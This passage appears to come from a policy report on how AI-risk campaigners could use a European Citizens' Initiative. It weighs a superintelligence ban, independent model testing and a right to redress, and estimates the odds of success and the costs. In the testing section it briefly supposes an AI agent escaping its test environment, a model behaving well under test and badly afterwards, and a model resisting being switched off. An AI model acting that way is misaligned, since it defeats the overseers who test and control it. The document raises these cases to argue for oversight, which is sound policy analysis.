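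The two London protests at the end of the year allow a small comparison of messages. On 21 November PauseAI held a rally for a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull the Plug marched against uncontrolled AI and the growth of data centres. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the first at around 1,000 people and the second at hundreds, but Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* gives "hundreds" for the first as well. One marcher told the agency he knew the danger sounded like science fiction, but many experts were warning of it.

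Rough estimates suggest that the November rally about catastrophe drew at least as many people as a broader protest in the same city. Different groups organised the two, and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight. Still, if warnings of catastrophe kept people away, the November rally should have been smaller.

In the United States, organisers have combined the messages. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a protest on 20 October, including a nurses' union, climate groups and student organisations. The page quotes AI researchers on the risk of extinction. Local speakers planned to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Because the protest mixes messages, its turnout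 could not show which one drew people.

### A warning with 150 million views

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of AI catastrophe in a post on X, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Forlini (2026).

Others had said much the same thing to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post got 6.1 million views and Sharma's got about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive by September. He adds that popular posts also spread because they are already spreading, so the number of views is not evidence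 that people found Coxon more convincing.

Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell", and a British member of parliament had proposed banning "out-of-control" AI development. A warning can evidently influence politicians without first prompting large street protests.

Two polls show no sign of a large jump in public worry. Later that month, 64% of respondents told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from February. The comparison is rough because Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

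About two dozen people gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco nine days after Coxon's post (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Forlini thinks such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon's readers had no obvious next step, whereas viewers of the videogames campaign's rescue video could sign an official form before a deadline. The post may have helped recruit people gradually, since the London rally in November was larger than any of PauseAI's earlier ones, but too much else happened that autumn to be sure.

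### Why data centres are different

The most effective public action on AI so far has been against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 American projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Together they were worth about $130 billion. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had welcomed the industry, but both moved to pause or restrict new projects that summer.

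Opposition to data centres has several of the features that helped successful initiatives. Residents know where the building will go, who wants to build it and which officials can refuse permission. Many also expect to pay for it through higher electricity prices, which worried 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey. This makes the issue more like a consumer grievance than most complaints about AI are, although people are objecting to an expected cost rather than the loss of something they bought.

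But the 75 projects do not show how many people took part. A few dozen determined residents can sometimes stop a building at a planning hearing, while the same number outside the European Parliament cannot stop an AI company in California. Local campaigners may have achieved more because they could influence the decision, not because more of them turned up.

The best evidence of public behaviour on chatbots and children comes from internet searches. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searching takes little effort, and interest can fade within days. Still, people looked up what governments could do about AI after reading about particular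 teenagers, which they had not done after reading warnings about humanity as a whole.

### Where the experiments and the European record disagree

European climate initiatives may have failed because students ran them on tiny budgets, while large charities ran the animal initiatives. In the message test, the same people compared all the messages, so no theme had a stronger organisation behind it. Extinction still came last, which makes it more likely that the initiatives' subjects explain part of the difference in their results.

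The two kinds of evidence conflict on jobs. Americans in the test chose messages about jobs most often, but Fair Transport, the trade union initiative on working conditions, collected only about 200,000 signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible reason. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to them as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore describe someone's biggest worry without giving them a reason to sign an initiative.

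Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, yet their messages about children ranked second even among people without children. This result fits the European record better than it fits their explanation. More than a million people signed an initiative for caged hens, and more than a million signed one for laboratory animals, without being at risk themselves. People may respond as strongly to a threat to someone they want to protect as to a threat to themselves.

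For people warning of AI catastrophe, the most important question is whether an account of extinction moves the public more when it has a recognisable victim, a named company and a date. Neither kind of evidence covers this, since the test compared extinction only with jobs and children. Stop TTIP and the Krefeld Appeal both collected millions of signatures against dangers that had not yet happened, after their organisers had tied those dangers to a particular treaty or missile.

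## What could an initiative on AI risk ask for, and would it be worth running?

An initiative on AI risk could ask for a lot within EU law, but it would probably be worth running only for a coalition that already had a large audience. A typical group would have about a 2.6% chance of affecting EU law at all. The best demand would probably be independent testing of the most capable AI models, with a power to keep failing models off the market.

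The table compares that demand with two others that campaigners might prefer. The ratings are judgements.

| | Ban on developing superintelligence | Outside testing and incident reporting | Right to redress for people harmed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Good for a ban on sale, doubtful for a ban on all development | Good | Good |
| Chance of registration | High, perhaps only in part | Very high | Very high |
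| Fit with Commission plans | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Appeal to signatories | Strong for a minority | Weak unless tied to a familiar harm | Probably the widest |
| Reduction in catastrophic risk | Large if it led to a treaty, otherwise small | Moderate | Small |

### How far the EU's powers reach

All three demands could rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can move freely. The AI Act rests mainly on this article, and so do its July 2026 amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). Ballarin planned to cite Article 114 and an article on social policy for his own AI initiative.

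Under the article, the EU can ban a dangerous product only if a common rule helps the internal market to work. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade or fair competition. Four years later the Court upheld a ban on selling tobacco for oral use, since national rules already differed and were obstructing trade.

Military AI is largely outside what an initiative can address. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

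Organisers could probably ask for an international treaty, since the General Court accepted in the Stop TTIP case that citizens may seek a decision to open negotiations. But when a treaty mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the EU's High Representative, not the Commission, recommends opening negotiations. A call for an "arms control" treaty on AI might therefore fail the registration check, while a call for a treaty on the safety of AI products would probably pass.

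The Commission may refuse registration only when a demand is manifestly outside its powers, so most of these limits matter more for its reply than for registration.

### A ban on superintelligence

Politicians elsewhere have already taken up this demand. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British lawmakers asked Andy Burnham's government to support the British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

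The simplest way to ban superintelligence in the EU would be to add it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Lawmakers extended that list in July to cover AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. But there is no agreed test for superintelligence that would let a judge recognise it as readily as a sexual deepfake. Lawmakers would need a substitute, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which would become less reliable as developers learned to do more with the same amount.

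A ban on selling superintelligence would also differ from a ban on developing it. The AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a system or model is placed on the market. A Californian company could therefore build a superintelligent model and use it only in its own offices without breaking an EU sales ban.

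The EU could also ban development on its own territory. EU law already does something similar for cosmetics, banning both animal tests and the sale of products tested on animals. But Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) notes the objection that most leading AI developers are outside Europe. Lawmakers could write the ban so that these developers had to choose between building superintelligence and selling to 450 million Europeans, which would be its main effect on them. The ban would be more valuable as a step towards a treaty that included the United States and China.

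The Commission might register only part of such an initiative. According to its guidance, the signature form then shows only the registered objectives, the Commission examines only those, and the organisers must explain the change on their website. A group that had promised its supporters a worldwide ban could end up collecting signatures for a European sales ban.

A ban also doesn't fit the Commission's plans. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier". According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she meant a meeting with the main AI companies on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. She also said Europe could draw great value from frontier technology without developing it. Europe would therefore lose little from a ban as a producer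 of these models, but it could lose a lot as a customer.

Supporters of a ban seem committed but few. The Statement on Superintelligence had 100,000 signatures about a month after its launch, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, and the later total of 134,015 suggests that growth then slowed. Even if every signatory were an EU citizen, they would make up only 13% of the signatures an initiative needs.

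### Outside testing and incident reporting

The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the largest risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July amendments gave companies more time to meet other duties but left these in force.

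The existing rules have gaps that organisers could ask the EU to close:

- **Who runs the tests.** Companies may test their own models. The AI Office can bring in independent experts, but the Act doesn't require an outside test of every leading model before release.
- **What counts as an incident.** The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment and staff stopped it in time, the company might not have to report it.
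- **What happens after a failure.** The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it normally acts once the model is on the market. Organisers could ask for a rule that a model must pass before anyone can sell it or use it widely inside the company.

This demand fits the Commission's plans better than the others do. The Commission says it will keep working with partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" in the same sentence as Russian attacks and extreme drought.

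Some members of Parliament want to go further. In an October debate, the German conservative Axel Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy, with mandatory testing before sale, incident notification and liability (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). On 12 November, Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a wider resolution on AI that also called for an international agreement on technologies affecting global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The resolution doesn't bind the Commission.

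But the Commission wants to pass fewer laws. Its plans for 2027 are limited and focus on competitiveness, economic security and cutting regulation, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the July amendments, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more rules while European developers fall behind.

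The Commission could also give its usual answer that existing law is enough. To make that answer harder, organisers would need to identify the gaps in the law precisely. They can do this in an annex of up to 5,000 characters and a draft law, since the 1,100 characters allowed for the official objectives are too few.

Testing is a dull subject for a campaign, and there is no obvious victim to point to. A comparison with medicines might help, because most people already expect somebody other than the manufacturer to check a drug before it goes on sale. "No powerful AI without an independent safety test" is short enough for the initiative's title. No initiative has tried an appeal like this, so we can only guess how popular it would be.

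The effect on catastrophic risk would depend on how good the tests were. A model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and testers may not know which dangers to look for. Still, the rule would cover American and Chinese models sold in Europe as well as European ones. Reports of near misses would also give the public evidence about a danger that many people still doubt.

### A right to redress

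The Commission has already treated this demand as within its powers. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but it later withdrew the proposal. According to the law firm MAAK, the withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, and the 2026 work programme contained no replacement.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already address some of the same issues. That revised directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other losses, even without proof that they were careless.

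Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. Victims can still struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused the harm, especially when an AI system acted by itself. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that "we never call it innovative" when a phone charger explodes, and she wants AI companies held to the same standards as other manufacturers.

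Her comparison shows why redress would probably appeal to the most people. People know what it is like to own a faulty product, and the parents of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots would be identifiable victims. Redress is also the closest of the three demands to a consumer grievance, although the record gives little reason to expect that alone to bring success.

However, an initiative might put pressure on the wrong institution. The Commission supported the directive, but national governments blocked it. A million signatures would entitle the organisers to a reply from the Commission but not from those governments. National campaigns in the most reluctant countries could be more useful.

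Redress would also do little about catastrophic risk. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but no company can pay out more than it is worth, so it has almost no more financial reason to avoid liability for a catastrophe costing a thousand times its value than for one that would just bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance might help, because insurers would want to inspect the models, but an initiative that asked for it would in effect be asking for outside testing again.

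### Which danger to name first

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with harms people already feel, such as threats to jobs or children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a founder, gives similar advice. The concern in both is that if a campaign opens with human extinction, most people will stop listening before they hear its demands.

PauseAI, led by Maxime Fournes, is more wary of present grievances. It wants a movement focused on catastrophic risk and distances itself from general hostility to AI. It considers drifting from its purpose one of the main ways it could fail.

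A good argument supports PauseAI's position. People who sign because chatbots harm children want safer chatbots for children. The Commission has already proposed the EU Kids Act, which covers chatbots used by minors, so it could tell the organisers it was dealing with the problem. The campaign would then have won its stated demand without making superintelligence any less dangerous. Also, at most about 4% of the videogames campaign's signatories had signed its organisers' next initiative after 51 days, which suggests that signatories don't easily move to a new cause.

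Hiding the real motive would be risky too. Organisers must name every sponsor who gives more than €500. If organisations known for warning about extinction paid for a campaign about jobs, a journalist could find out within minutes. Supporters would reasonably feel used, and opponents could dismiss the concern about jobs as a pretext.

Campaigners who prefer to focus on familiar harms can reply that they can lead with those harms without hiding their other aims. The "Ban Glyphosate" organisers led with the chemical's presence in people's bodies and openly asked for a future without pesticides. But the Commission granted only the part of their demand that was easiest to accept, which supports the case against leading with familiar harms. Organisers should therefore leave out any request that they would be sorry to win by itself.

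A third approach is a single demand that serves both purposes. Voss's proposal for testing, incident notification and liability does this, although he was discussing policy, not how to win signatures. Parents would get a check on the chatbots their children use, and people worried about catastrophe would get a check on whether a model could escape human control.

PauseAI tried something similar with its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which began with employment and used it to open a conversation about catastrophic risk. PauseAI also says that in a discussion at the end of the London march in February 2026, people who had come because of present harms moved towards supporting a pause. That is encouraging for the third approach, but those people were already willing to spend a Saturday protesting about AI, and the account comes from one of the organisers.

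The weakness of a joint demand is that the two kinds of test have little in common. Checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager does not show whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon or resist being switched off, so the Commission could require the first kind of test and ignore the second.

For an initiative, the third approach still looks best, as long as the official text names loss of control alongside the more familiar harms. Everyone who signs sees that text, so nobody could later complain of being misled. Videos and speeches could start with whatever each audience cares about most. Naming loss of control would put some people off, but the organisers need signatures from only about one EU citizen in 450.

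### The odds of changing the law

About 12% of registered initiatives have become valid. Of the fourteen valid initiatives that have had a reply, three left some trace in binding EU law, and one of those traces was a set of customs codes. Roughly, then, a typical registered initiative has a 0.12 × 3/14, or about 2.6%, chance of becoming valid and leaving a trace in binding law.

The result depends heavily on who runs the campaign. Nine of the twenty initiatives that declared more than €100,000 became valid, compared with about six of the roughly 80 others.

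| Kind of campaign | Chance of becoming valid | Chance of a change in law if valid | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical registered initiative | 12% | 3 in 14 | 2.6% |
| Little declared funding | 7.5% | 3 in 14 | 1.6% |
| Well funded | 45% | 3 in 14 | 9.6% |
| Well funded, counting only laws that grant part of the demand | 45% | 2 in 14 | 6.4% |
| The same, with half the chance of becoming valid | 22.5% | 2 in 14 | 3.2% |

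The last row is probably the most realistic for a well-organised campaign on AI risk. It halves the chance of validity because all ten initiatives on large-scale dangers failed and because sponsors tend to choose campaigns that would have done well anyway. The size of the reduction is a guess.

All these figures could be too high, because the EU might have passed some of the same laws without an initiative. They could also be too low for AI, because many of the ten danger initiatives had almost no organisation behind them and interest in AI is growing quickly.

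Time is a more serious problem. If organisers asked for registration in January 2027 and took all the time the rules allow, they would get a reply around the end of 2029, when a new Commission is due to take office. A faster campaign might get one in 2028. The food transparency law came about eighteen months after the reply to "Ban Glyphosate", and the drinking water law almost seven years after the reply to Right2Water. People who expect superintelligence within a few years should therefore value a law won this way much less than one that Parliament could pass sooner.

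### What the campaign would cost

The first fourteen valid initiatives declared median funding of about €220,000. At a 3.2% chance of success, that is an average of almost €7 million per law influenced, and at 9.6% it is about €2.3 million. Either amount could be well worth spending on a law that made a catastrophe noticeably less likely, but far too much to spend on a customs code.

Existing AI groups would also struggle to raise the money. PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years across more than 15 countries, so one initiative could cost more than a third of that. An initiative would need help from larger organisations, and a coalition of consumer, parents' and children's groups would bring members as well as money.

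An initiative would also take up volunteers' and staff members' time. In the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *What happens after 1 million signatures in a European citizens’ initiative* (2026), Matteo Cadeddu of "My Voice, My Choice" says his team spent about a year preparing, another collecting signatures and another dealing with the EU institutions.

Working with officials after the signatures are collected may be harder than collecting them. Zálešák says the videogames organisers had to explain legal and technical details to officials and gain their trust, which he found "less visible but more demanding" than the public campaign. An AI group would need people who could answer detailed questions about model testing, and those people could advise lawmakers without waiting for an initiative.

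### Benefits without a new law

A million signatures would bring the organisers a meeting with the Commission, a hearing in Parliament and press coverage. The EU also informs every national parliament when it receives a valid initiative, which could be useful because national governments control military AI.

PauseAI argues that politicians lack this kind of public support. In its view, many legislators who accept the danger do nothing because they face pressure from industry but not from voters. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, who agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

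This is one politician's remark, reported by a group that was raising money at the time. But the British government's response to Sobel's bill fits the argument, since the support of more than 70 lawmakers didn't change the government's position. The 405 votes for the European Parliament's resolution are evidence against it, because members were willing to support international rules on AI without a million signatures. However, the resolution was not binding, and voting for one carries little political risk.

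An initiative that falls short of a million signatures gets no hearing, but its organisers can keep the contact details of anyone who agreed to hear from them. People who sign online can also choose to receive updates through the Commission's system. If an AI initiative collected as many signatures as Reclaim Your Face and one signatory in ten agreed, the organisers would gain nearly 8,000 contacts. That would be valuable to a group the size of PauseAI, although an ordinary petition would collect email addresses much more easily.

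### The danger of failing in public

A very low signature total could persuade politicians that nobody cares about AI risk. Every initiative's count is public, and it stays visible even if the organizers withdraw the initiative. The Commission then cancels the signatures but keeps a page about the initiative in its archive.

A low signature count doesn't always do much harm. An initiative in defence of European agriculture closed in July 2025 with 4,432 signatures, according to citizens-initiative.eu. Few people would have concluded that farmers lacked political influence, because they had blocked roads across Europe with their tractors the year before. People campaigning on AI risk have shown no comparable strength, since their largest rally, held in London in November 2026, drew about 1,000 people even by the highest estimate. A politician looking for evidence of public concern might therefore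 take a failed initiative as a sign that there is little.

The damage would also depend on what the organisers had promised. The students behind the aviation fuel initiative used it only for publicity. AI campaigners could do the same, but they would find it harder to recruit volunteers for a campaign they expected to lose.

### Other ways to spend the effort

A petition to the European Parliament would take much less work than an initiative, since one person can submit it. The petitioner could ask Parliament to examine whether the Commission is properly enforcing the AI Act's duties on providers of the most capable models, but couldn't request a new law. A petition that nobody notices would also be less embarrassing than an initiative that collects only 5,000 signatures.

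National campaigns are better for demands that the EU can't meet, such as limits on military AI. They could also change how governments vote in Brussels, where governments stopped the AI Liability Directive. Campaigners would need only one language in most countries and could concentrate on places where they already have supporters. But one country's ban would do little unless others followed.

Direct lobbying has the best recent results. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, so Parliament and the Council must have added them during negotiations. They adopted the final text less than eight months after the proposal, a shorter time than most initiatives take to reach the Commission. The banned material had obvious victims and few defenders, so a requirement for outside testing would take longer to pass. But campaigners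 could seek one through a similar amendment the next time lawmakers revise the AI Act.

Members of the European Parliament could also use the Digital Fairness Act more narrowly, to propose compensation for people harmed by chatbots with addictive or exploitative designs. The Parliament's paper *Digital Fairness Act* lists addictive design and practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities among the problems the Act should address. Compensation would help some victims, but consumer law is poorly suited to regulating the danger of losing control of AI.

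If a coalition still wants an initiative, it can test its support before the official time limit starts. Volt Europa, a pan-European political party, is building a list of people who have agreed to hear about new initiatives as soon as they open, because it thinks most initiatives fail by starting from scratch. An AI coalition could aim to sign up, say, 100,000 such people across at least seven countries before asking for registration. If it fell short, it would have lost a few months of work but would still have the list.
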